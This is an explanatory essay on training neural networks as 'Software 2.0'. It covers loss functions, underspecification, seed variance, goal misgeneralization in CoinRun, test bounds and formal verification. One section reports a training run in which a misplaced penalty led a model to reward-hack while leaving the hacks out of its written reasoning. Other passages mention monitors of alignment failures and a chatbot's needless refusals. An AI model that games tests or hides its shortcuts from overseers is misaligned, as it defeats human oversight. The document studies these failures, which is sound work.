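Here N is the number of examples, x₁ is the first picture and y₁ its label, w stands for all the weights, f(x₁; w) is the network's score for that picture, and ℓ is the loss on one example.

Training can't directly minimise the number of mistakes. If the sorter calls everything above 0.5 a cat, adding a thousandth to one weight will nearly always leave the number of mistakes unchanged. The rate of change is then zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the weight. Training instead minimises a loss, which Renda and colleagues describe as a smooth relaxation of the real requirement. They point out that different relaxations have different properties.

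Losses differ in how heavily they count confident mistakes. If the network gives "cat" a score of 0.3 on a picture labelled "cat", the squared loss is 0.49. The logarithmic loss, which classifiers more often use, is −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.20. If the score is 0.01 instead, the squared loss doubles to 0.98, while the logarithmic loss nearly quadruples to 4.61. Training with the logarithmic loss therefore pushes the network more strongly to correct confident mistakes, but also to reproduce wrong labels, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog.

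The team also picks the network's architecture, which includes its layout and size. Blocks of processor instructions vary in length, so Renda and colleagues used a standard layout for text that accepts sequences of any length. They wanted speed, so they tried a range of sizes and kept the smallest network whose average error stayed under 10 percent. A larger network can fit its training examples more closely but takes longer to run.

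### Following the gradient

Training then repeats the same small correction as in the photograph sorter, written here for all the weights at once:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient, ∇L(w), lists how fast the average loss changes with each weight. With a large dataset, the computer estimates the gradient from a small random sample of examples at each step, because using them all would take too long.

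Programmers used to derive the formulas for the gradient by hand, and had to do it again whenever they changed the network. Automatic differentiation software now does this for them, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* calls it a "game changer". Changing the loss is about as close as Software 2.0 comes to ordinary programming. In the textbook's sample program, the squared loss is a single line of Python, and someone who wants a different loss edits that line and runs the training again.

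According to the textbook, search methods that don't use gradients work only for fewer than about ten adjustable numbers, while gradient methods work for billions. Renda and colleagues compared the two approaches on the simulator llvm-mca, which has 11,265 whole-number settings that describe the processor. With values chosen by experts, its predictions for one Intel chip were off by 25.0 percent on average. The simulator has no gradient, so the researchers trained a network to imitate it under many different settings, used the network's gradient to find better ones, and put those back into the simulator. The error fell slightly, to 23.7 percent. With the same amount of computing, OpenTuner, a search tool that doesn't use gradients, never got the error below 100 percent.

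The team also has to decide when to stop training. It can set the number of passes through the data in advance, or train until the loss on the validation set stops falling. Renda and colleagues trained their main network for 500 passes and kept the version with the lowest validation loss.

### Two weights, three programs

A low loss on the examples can leave the program's other answers undecided. The smallest case that shows this has two weights, and it is easy to work by hand:

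f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ be 1 if a picture shows pointed ears and −1 if it doesn't, and let x₂ be 1 or −1 in the same way for a sofa. An answer of 1 means "cat" and −1 means "not cat". The dataset has two examples. A cat on a sofa, (1, 1), has the label 1. A garden with neither cat nor sofa, (−1, −1), has the label −1. With squared loss, the average is

L = ½ [(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (−w₁ − w₂ + 1)²] = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

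The loss depends on the two weights only through their sum. Its rate of change with respect to either weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1), so every step adds the same amount to both. Their sum moves towards 1, while their difference doesn't change.

Training starts from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.25. The rate is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2 for each weight, so each rises by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. At the new weights, (0.5, 0.5), the loss and the gradient are both zero, so training ends after one step. If training starts from (0.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 0.5) instead, the sum is still 0, so each weight also rises by 0.5.

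| Starting weights | Final weights | Final loss | Answer for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |

With a smaller step size, training takes more steps to reach the same weights. A step size of 0.5 is too large because the sum alternates between 0 and 2 forever.

The input (1, −1) is a cat in the garden, with ears and no sofa. The program (1, 0) uses only the ears and classifies the picture correctly. The program (0, 1) uses only the sofa and classifies it as "not cat", while (0.5, 0.5) is exactly undecided. All three fit the dataset perfectly. When programs fit the same examples but behave differently on other inputs, the problem is called underspecification.

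More data of the same kind would not help. Adding a thousand pictures each of cats on sofas and empty gardens would not change the difference between the weights. Even the second example was redundant, because this model's output for (−1, −1) is always the negative of its output for (1, 1). All three programs would also classify every test picture correctly if the test pictures were held out from the same albums.

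Labelling the cat in the garden as 1 supplies an example of the missing kind and adds the requirement w₁ − w₂ = 1. Only the weights (1, 0) satisfy both this and w₁ + w₂ = 1, so training now ends there from every starting point, given a suitable step size. Two independent requirements are enough to determine the weights of a two-weight model. Networks commonly have many more weights than training examples, so many different programs usually fit the examples.

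It is hard to know which example to ask for. Karpathy's editing tool would suggest pictures about which the network is uncertain, so it would miss the picture that matters most here, the cat in the garden. The program that relies on the sofa outputs a full −1 for that picture, as confident an answer as it gives for anything in its dataset. The tool would flag the picture only if training had happened to start from (0, 0). One way to find it is to train several networks from different starting points and label the pictures on which they disagree. This method also applies to large networks, which can disagree on unusual inputs even when they differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

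A programmer can also write a preference into the loss. Adding 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²), a mild penalty on large weights, makes training end at about (0.498, 0.498) from all three starts, so the result no longer depends on the starting weights. But the answer for the cat in the garden is now 0 every time, which is still wrong, because a general preference for small weights contains no information about cats.

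### How many programs fit the examples

For functions with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer, it is possible to count the candidates exactly. With n yes-or-no inputs, or bits, there are 2ⁿ different inputs. A function gives each of them one of two answers, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. Each distinct example fixes one answer and halves the number that remain. After m examples the count is

2^(2ⁿ − m)

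Five bits give 32 possible inputs and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible yes-or-no functions. Twenty examples cover well over half of the inputs but still leave 2¹² = 4,096 functions that fit all of them. On any one of the 12 unseen inputs, half of these functions output yes and half output no. Without a reason to prefer one function to another, the twenty examples give no information about the other twelve inputs.

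A photograph for the sorter consists of 19,200 8-bit numbers, or 153,600 bits, so the number of possible pictures has more than 46,000 digits. No dataset will ever cover a noticeable share of them.

Networks do learn useful things from a few thousand photographs, so something other than the examples must narrow down the possible functions. The architecture rules out some of them. A single unit that outputs yes when its weighted sum is positive can compute only 94,572 of the 4.3 billion functions of five bits, whatever its weights. Such a restriction helps only if the function we want is among those that remain. For example, no such unit can compute whether an odd number of its five inputs are on, however many examples it is trained on. The starting weights and the training procedure narrow down the functions further, as they did in the two-weight model, though nobody chose how they do so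 with recognizing cats in mind.

### FlashFill and older programming by example

Researchers were working on programming by example long before Karpathy's essay, mostly to help people who can't write code. They built many prototypes, but few came into wide use. The best-known exception is FlashFill, which Microsoft built into Excel 2013. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research had described it in 2011 in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*.

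Suppose a column contains full names, and next to "Ada Lovelace" the user types "Lovelace". A great many small programs would produce that result, including these five:

| Candidate program | Ada Lovelace | Alan Turing | Mary Ann Evans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed text "Lovelace" | Lovelace | Lovelace | Lovelace |
| The last eight characters | Lovelace | n Turing | nn Evans |
| Everything after the first space | Lovelace | Turing | Ann Evans |
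| The second word | Lovelace | Turing | Ann |
| The last word | Lovelace | Turing | Evans |

The two-weight model had the same ambiguity. A second example, "Turing", rules out the first two candidates and leaves three that agree on every two-word name. Only a longer name, such as Mary Ann Evans, separates them.

FlashFill deals with it differently from a network. Gulwani designed a small language whose programs cut pieces out of the input text and join them together, with fixed text in between if necessary. The system finds the programs in this language that reproduce the examples. There can be astronomically many, but they share most of their parts, so a compact structure can hold them all at once, and each new example removes the ones that fail. The system then ranks the remaining programs, with simpler ones first, and applies the top one to the rest of the column. In Gulwani's design,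 it can also find the rows on which the remaining programs disagree and ask the user to fill one in, which rules out some of those programs.

The ranking is a guess about what people usually want. The designers first wrote it by hand, but in 2015 Rishabh Singh and Gulwani trained it from examples, which brought a little of Software 2.0 into the older method. Even a good ranking will sometimes fail. If the top-ranked program takes the last word, a user who wants "van Beethoven" from "Ludwig van Beethoven" will have to correct it.

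But the result is a short program, and a person who reads "take the last word" can predict its answer for a new name. Excel's users usually see only the filled column, not the program, but they can at least skim the column. The weights (1, 0) are just as easy to read, since one is for ears and the other for sofas. A network with millions of weights can't be read this way, and training produces one candidate without listing the others.

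FlashFill trades range for clarity. Gulwani could design a language for spreadsheet text because he knew what operations people perform on it. Nobody has designed a language in which "contains a cat" is a short program, so the photograph sorter needed a network.

### What a compiler guarantees

Karpathy's comparison of training with compiling is weakest on inputs outside the dataset. A correct compiler's binary does whatever the source code specifies for an input, even if neither the programmer nor the compiler's makers thought of that input. A dataset specifies nothing beyond its own examples, so training has no specified behavior to preserve on other inputs.

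Renda and colleagues used the word "compilation" for a network too, and their experiment makes the difference measurable, because the network was meant to replace an existing program. Write p(x) for the simulator's prediction on a block of instructions x, and s(x) for the network's. A perfect replacement satisfies

s(x) = p(x) for every x

The condition they actually set for their network was

average of |s(x) − p(x)| / p(x) over the dataset ≤ 10%

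The network met the condition, with an average deviation of 9.1 percent, and ran 1.6 times as fast as the simulator on the same processor. But a network that matched the simulator exactly on 90 blocks out of 100 and was off by 91 percent on the other ten would have the same average. The condition also doesn't cover blocks unlike those in the dataset.

The trade was reasonable for this job because users lost little accuracy for the extra speed. The simulator's predictions differed from the real chip's timings by 25.0 percent on average, and the network's by 27.1 percent. Customers would complain if a company accepted a similar loss of accuracy in its billing program.

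Compilers have bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. This method works because the source code determines the correct output, so if two compilers produce binaries that give different outputs, at least one compiler has a bug. By contrast, two networks trained on the same photographs can classify the cat in the garden differently even if nothing went wrong in either training run.

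Researchers have proved the guarantee for some compilers. Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found no wrong translations in the proved part. Nobody can state a matching theorem for the photograph sorter, because it would have to define, for every possible picture, whether the picture contains a cat.

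The C language also leaves some behaviour open. If a program reads past the end of a list, the language standard puts no limit on what happens next. But the standard describes these situations, so a careful programmer can avoid them. A dataset leaves behaviour open for every input that isn't among its examples, and no document lists which of those inputs the trained network will handle badly.

A held-out test set does provide a guarantee of its own, which is statistical. Suppose the test pictures are a random sample from the same source as the pictures in use, and played no part in the training. Then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the error rate in use will, with 95 percent confidence, lie within

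√(ln(40) / 2m)

of the error rate on m test pictures. For 1,000 pictures that is 4.3 percentage points. This is a real promise, and FlashFill's users get nothing like it. But it concerns an average over one source of pictures. If the source consists of albums in which every cat lies on a sofa, the promise holds perfectly well for the program that looks for sofas, and does nothing for an owner who moves to a house with a garden.

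### A penalty in the wrong place

Gaps in the examples leave the program's behaviour to chance. A mistake in the objective is worse in one respect, because training then steadily moves the program towards the wrong behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reported such a mistake at Google.

In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by a shortcut that its developers did not want. For example, a model that has to write code might return the answers that the tests expect instead of solving the problem. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often includes a plan to take a shortcut, so people can read it to check on the model. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

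To see why that matters, suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 60 percent of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average. A shortcut always passes and earns 1, and the penalty is 0.5.

| Attempt | Reward if the penalty applies to the solution | Reward if it applies to the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.5 | 1 |

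If the penalty applies to the solution, an honest attempt scores highest, provided the scoring process can recognise a shortcut. If the penalty applies to the reasoning instead, training will make unmentioned shortcuts more common because they score highest, even if nobody wrote an instruction to hide them.

Measurements in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), are consistent with this. They come from a small training run that did not produce any model Google released. Over the course of training, words to do with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 percent more frequent. Someone who watched only the words would have concluded that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2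 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If those features track real hacks, for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were about 1,260 at the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 888 to about 801. That 10 percent drop is much smaller than the 61 percent drop in the word count, so something else must also have lowered the word count. Perhaps the model wrote less about each hack it mentioned.

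In a comparable run at Google, after developers hid the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though it rests on one small run and one comparison. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise in hacking, since training by trial and reward often makes models exploit their scoring more, even without a misplaced penalty.

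In the compiler analogy, this was a bug in the source code, and training implemented it as written. An ordinary bug might crash the program or fail a test, but here the reward could keep rising as expected, and Google's researchers saw the fault only when they measured the solutions separately from the words. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Moving the penalty to the right place may take one line of code, but weights already trained with the old line still carry its effects, so the team has to train again from a version saved before the mistake.

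## Testing the trained network on inputs the examples did not cover

The photograph sorter's error rate on its held-out test pictures is an estimate of its error rate in use, as long as the test pictures and the pictures it sorts in use are independent random draws from the same source. The critics of Software 2.0 worry about pictures from any other source.

### What a test without failures proves

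Suppose the sorter makes no mistakes on n test pictures. Its failure rate in use, p, could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the pictures it fails on. If each picture has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

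n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a network passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate can be bounded below about 1 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and a person who checks a picture every two seconds would need nearly 1,700 hours for that. This bound is much tighter than the 4.3 percentage points that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 1,000 pictures, because it applies only when no test fails. A single failure in n tests raises it to about 4.7/n.

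The tests have to be independent, so a burst of twelve nearly identical photos counts as roughly one test. They also have to be new. If the team retrains the sorter after each failure and repeats the same test until nothing fails, passing that test is only weak evidence that the sorter will handle new inputs.

The bound no longer holds when the inputs change, because p depends on the pictures as well as on the network. Suppose the sorter misses every cat in a garden but gets everything else right, and garden cats make up one in 10,000 of the album pictures. A test of 3,000 album pictures has about a 74 percent chance of containing no garden cats. If it contains none, the team sees no failures and correctly concludes that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. Then the owner moves to a house with a garden, and one picture in five shows the cat in the garden. The failure rate is now 20 percent,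 two hundred times the bound, although the weights are the same.

### One hundred runs of the same program

How a network handles inputs that its training examples did not cover can depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) demonstrated this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using BERT, a language network that Google had released the year before for other teams to fine-tune. They fine-tuned the same copy of BERT 100 times on the same examples, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer.

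The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, the answer is usually yes when the second sentence uses only words from the first. A network can therefore do well either by working out who did what to whom or by noticing that the words overlap, and the examples hardly distinguish the two rules.

On ordinary test sentences, the 100 networks were almost interchangeable. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and pairs of networks gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. McCoy and his co-authors then tested them on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor," although both sentences use the same words. When the subject and object were swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent and averaged 19 percent. Tossing a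 coin would score 50 percent, and a network that relied entirely on word overlap would score zero.

The networks had mostly learned to rely on word overlap, and how strongly they did so depended on the random seed. Choosing the best seed wouldn't have helped much, since even the best network got a third of the swaps wrong. The seed made hardly any difference for passive sentences. No network scored above 4 percent when it had to recognize that "the student was stopped by the doctor" doesn't mean the student stopped the doctor.

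McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points and that nothing in training favors one over another. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis that supports this. The networks that did relatively well on overlapping sentences and the ones that failed lie in separate low regions of the loss, so they look more like two different programs than one program with some noise.

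### Pixelated photographs and unfamiliar cameras

A year later a team of forty researchers, most of them at Google, looked for the same problem in many kinds of model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, begin with a case small enough to work out by hand, a standard model of an epidemic. It has two adjustable numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days that a person stays infectious. In the first weeks, cases grow at the rate

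β − 1/D

so early case counts determine this difference and nothing else. With β = 0.3 and D = 5, cases grow by about 10 percent a day. With β = 0.15 and D = 20 they do exactly the same. But the largest share of the population that is ill at once is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD. That comes to 6 percent for the first pair of numbers and 30 percent for the second. More weeks of early counts won't decide between them. Epidemiologists use a different kind of evidence, such as how long patients actually remain infectious.

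For images, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network for classifying photographs, with different seeds. It also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images. It then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. Some used artificially damaged photographs, and another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

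| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The training photographs did not determine whether a network's way of recognizing objects should still work on pixelated images, and the ResNet copies differed in this respect. The spread in their scores was more than twenty times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on pixelated ones. But every copy did far worse on pixelated photographs, and the spread was small compared with that drop, so the seed explains only a little of the failure.

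Two networks can also have similar average accuracy but disagree on many individual photographs. Two ResNet copies had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but gave different answers to 51 percent of its photographs, compared with 16 percent of the ordinary photographs.

In one of the medical cases, a network was trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training photographs came from four types of camera, so they did not determine how the network should classify pictures from a fifth. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies with different random starting weights and found that their accuracy varied more on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test. The smaller number of pictures from that camera does not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). The probabilities of disease that two of the copies gave were similarly reliable for the four original cameras,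 but differed markedly in reliability for the fifth. A clinic that buys a new camera could therefore get different diagnoses depending on which copy the supplier shipped.

The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten copies of a network for identifying skin conditions seemed to vary unusually in accuracy on one of four skin types (p = 0.03), but chance could explain the variation on the other three. With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 11 percent of the time. D'Amour's team calls this part of the study exploratory.

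Varying the seed does not expose every bad rule. The team contrasts its results with an earlier skin cancer network that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink did help predict cancer in that training data, so the program with the lowest loss would use it, and every copy probably would too.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent, a network that chooses the character's moves, on 100,000 generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

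"Go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on all of those levels. To find out which rule the agent followed, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent earns little reward on new inputs but still acts competently, as if it were pursuing some other goal. Such an agent can do much more damage than one that fails by falling into the first pit, because it can get further.

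A third rule, "go to the wall", also fitted the training levels. The researchers tested it by making the wall at the end permeable. In all 114 episodes where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different rules from the same rewards.

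In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, but the training did not determine whether the colour or the shape mattered. When Langosco and colleagues then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time.

Unlike the BERT runs, these agents behaved consistently across seeds. They learned "go right" every time, probably because it was easier to learn. This partly answers the critics, since it shows that behaviour outside the training data isn't always arbitrary. But a programmer can't look up beforehand which behaviour training will produce.

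More varied training levels largely fixed the problem. The agent's goal generalized much better once 2 percent of the levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example of how a system can learn the wrong lesson from its training.

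### Larger networks and broader data

All of these networks are small by current standards, but larger networks do not always vary less between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small dataset, and the larger one's error rate varied almost three times as much.

Studies of language models trained from scratch are more encouraging. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 training runs of models with 14 to 410 million weights and found them mostly consistent, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used some of the same runs to measure how far the models' predictions of the next word differed. The predictions diverged early in training and later converged again, faster in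 larger models and not at all in the smallest. For rare words, the predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. This is what one would expect if the examples determine little about rare words, which appear least often in the data.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the benchmark scores of larger models, with 1.3 billion weights, still varied greatly by seed, even when the order of the data was fixed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that for some skills the runs split into two groups, one that learns the skill and one that doesn't. According to that paper, making a model larger mainly raises its odds of learning the skill. All of these models are much smaller than current chatbots.

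Even if larger models agree more, they may agree on the wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes.

In the largest direct comparison of network size and training data, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 networks that match pictures with text, with up to 3.6 billion weights. One test places a city car or a country car on a city or country background, along with a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. A network that relies on the background will call a pickup truck on a city street a city car. The score is the network's accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object.

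Larger networks tended to do better on ordinary photographs (a rank correlation of 0.68), but size made no measurable difference on the cars (0.05). The correlation with the amount of training data fell less, from 0.59 on ordinary photographs to 0.41 on the cars. Careful data selection also seemed to matter. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion pictures averaged 78.7 percent on the cars, while models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size averaged 54.1. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to the filtering alone, which is too strong because the two groups of models also differed in other ways. A buyer could not have told from the ordinary test which models would do poorly on the cars. Two of the models scored about 83 percent on ordinary photographs, but one scored 86.4 percent on the cars and the other 31.2.

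Other work on images roughly agrees. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models were more robust to changes such as snow, though partly because they were more accurate to begin with. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that enlarging ordinary classifiers did little or nothing to improve their performance on changed inputs.

Broader data helps most if it contains cases that separate the possible rules. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many such cases training needs. In its simplest game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner of a maze. Let α be the share of training mazes with the cheese somewhere else, and let the reward for a maze be at most 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses reward only in those mazes, so its average reward is at most α below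 the best possible. Real training stops within some small amount ε of the best, so if α ≤ ε, it can produce this mouse. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar result for training that can't distinguish between two goals. Both proofs show that training can produce the wrong goal, but not how likely that is.

In the experiments, ordinary training needed separating cases to make up about 10 percent of the training data in two games and 1 percent in a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a method that repeatedly trains on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. These tend to be the separating ones, and the method usually needed far fewer of them. However, it must be able to find or create such mazes, and someone must have defined the correct reward for them. In the most complicated game, poor estimates of the best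 achievable reward made one version of the method do worse than ordinary training.

A little variety in the examples can also make training less predictable. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained networks with 50 random seeds on each of several mixtures of sentences. The networks memorized uniform data and learned a general rule from diverse data, but training was unstable on mixtures in between.

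Very broad data also has accidental patterns of its own. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied leading chatbots of late 2025, whose makers had fine-tuned them on many separate collections of examples. These models knew far more than BERT and would have had no trouble with the example of the doctor and the lawyer. Yet when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. GPT-5.1 answered a few everyday sentences containing the word "if" with computer code. The researchers attribute such errors to the collections, which show a behaviour but seldom show where it should stop.

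This evidence suggests that a team with the budget for only one improvement should add examples on which the likely rules give different outputs, rather than use a larger network.

### A testing procedure

The team can start by training several copies of the photograph sorter with different seeds. If one run in five produces a sorter that relies on sofas, five runs will include both sorters that do and sorters that don't about 67 percent of the time, and ten runs will 89 percent of the time. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small number of models is enough to estimate how much they disagree, as long as they also differ in their training data and settings. The copies also help the team compare designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that variation between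 seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one medical imaging model better than another.

Because the copies may all share a fault, as the CoinRun agents did, the team also needs tests that separate the rules it can think of. Someone writes down what else could explain the labels: sofas, indoor light, a subject in the middle of the frame. For each, the team collects pictures on which that rule gives the wrong answer. There are several ways to do this:

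- Split the existing test pictures into groups, such as indoors and outdoors, and compare the accuracy of each group.
- Change all the pictures in one respect, for example by using a different phone.
- Make matched pairs that differ in a single detail, such as the same cat on a sofa and on a lawn, and check whether the answer changes.

The 3/n rule applies within each group. If the sorter makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen garden cats, its failure rate on garden cats from that source is probably below 1 percent, wherever the owner lives. Finding 300 garden cats in the old albums would require about three million pictures.

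Nobody will think of every rule, so Murray and colleagues built a tool that searches for failures in chatbots. It combines up to five features of a question, such as "is in Russian" or "is about cars", and a language model writes questions with those features. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails, and the next round uses more of the features found in the worst cases. In the search for needless refusals, all 75 answers collected from GPT-5.1 were failures. Such a search can reveal a bad rule, but because it looks for failures and keeps the worst, it doesn't measure how often GPT-5.1 refuses ordinary users and can't supply the 3/n bound.

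After release, the team has to watch for changes in the inputs. It can do this without labels by keeping a few of the copies running and counting how often they disagree. The copies of BiT disagreed on 6 percent of ordinary photographs and 25 percent of those in ObjectNet, so a similar jump would be a good reason to look at what users are photographing. Averaging the copies' answers may also help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that groups of small models did better than larger single models on unfamiliar inputs.

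Some developers train a separate model to flag bad behaviour, but that model can also fail on inputs its examples did not cover. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), training such monitors on more varied failures reliably improved detection of some new kinds of failure but did little for others. The team should therefore also label a fresh random sample of pictures from time to time, to get a new bound for the pictures people are taking now. It has to repeat the tests after any further training, because fine-tuning can change behaviour well outside its subject, as Schreiber and Goldstein found in some language models (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026).

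### Ordinary programs and incomplete specifications

Ordinary software is also underspecified. Nobody writes a complete specification of a word processor, and its testers try only a tiny sample of the possible documents. Under the 3/n bound, handwritten code needs just as much testing as a trained network. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft programs that may fail at most once in a billion hours. By this bound, showing that a program meets that standard takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

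Descriptions in English leave gaps too. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave language models incomplete descriptions of programming tasks and collected ten programs for each. On 50 to 73 percent of these tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks, all ten programs behaved identically, so comparing them would not have shown a user that the description was incomplete. The CoinRun agents also agreed with each other, and their agreement was misleading in the same way.

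Ordinary programs can also fail on inputs that nobody tested, but a person can read their code, which makes each test more informative. For example, if an airline refunds tickets up to 24 hours after purchase and its program compares the number of hours with 24, a reader can see that the program treats every smaller number alike. Tests at 23, 24 and 25 hours then cover practically all purchases. Nobody can see from the sorter's weights that it treats all cats on lawns alike, so a test on one lawn is much weaker evidence about another.

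It is also easier to show that ordinary software is wrong. In 1994, a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor divided certain numbers incorrectly, about one random pair in nine billion by Intel's estimate. Testing had missed the fault, but nobody could dispute the right answers, because arithmetic defines the result of every division. Engineers traced the errors to missing entries in a table, and chip makers began to rely much more on mathematical proof.

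### What a proof can establish

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a stated requirement on every input in a stated set. It works for networks too. Take a single unit that computes a score from the 19,200 numbers in a picture, each between 0 and 1. If nobody changes any of these numbers by more than ε, the score changes by at most

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

Suppose the sizes of the weights add up to 20 and ε is 0.01. The score can move by at most 0.2, so a picture that scores 0.8 stays above 0.5 whatever combination of small changes an attacker makes. The calculation covers all of these changes, which no number of tests could do.

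In a network with several layers, a verifier carries such ranges forward through each layer. The ranges soon become wider than necessary, and the proof may fail even though the requirement holds. An exact method considers two cases for every unit, because a negative total becomes zero and any other total passes through unchanged. With 300 units that could mean 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a practical verifier has to rule out most of them without examining each one.

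In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked requirements for a set of 45 networks, each with 300 units, designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One requirement was that the network's score for "no conflict" stay within a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. They proved some requirements of this kind for particular networks and found inputs that violated others. Verifiers have since handled considerably larger networks, but exact methods are still far from being able to handle the largest language models.

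Even with faster verifiers, somebody would still have to write the requirement. This was possible for the aircraft networks because their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and because they imitated an existing table of advice. For the photograph sorter, the team can require that a slight change to a picture never changes the answer, but this doesn't ensure that the sorter recognizes cats. A sorter that looks for sofas could be correctly proven to meet the requirement on every test picture.

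Proving that the sorter finds cats would require a mathematical definition of a cat picture. The team collected examples to avoid writing that definition, which would be most of the work of writing the program by hand.

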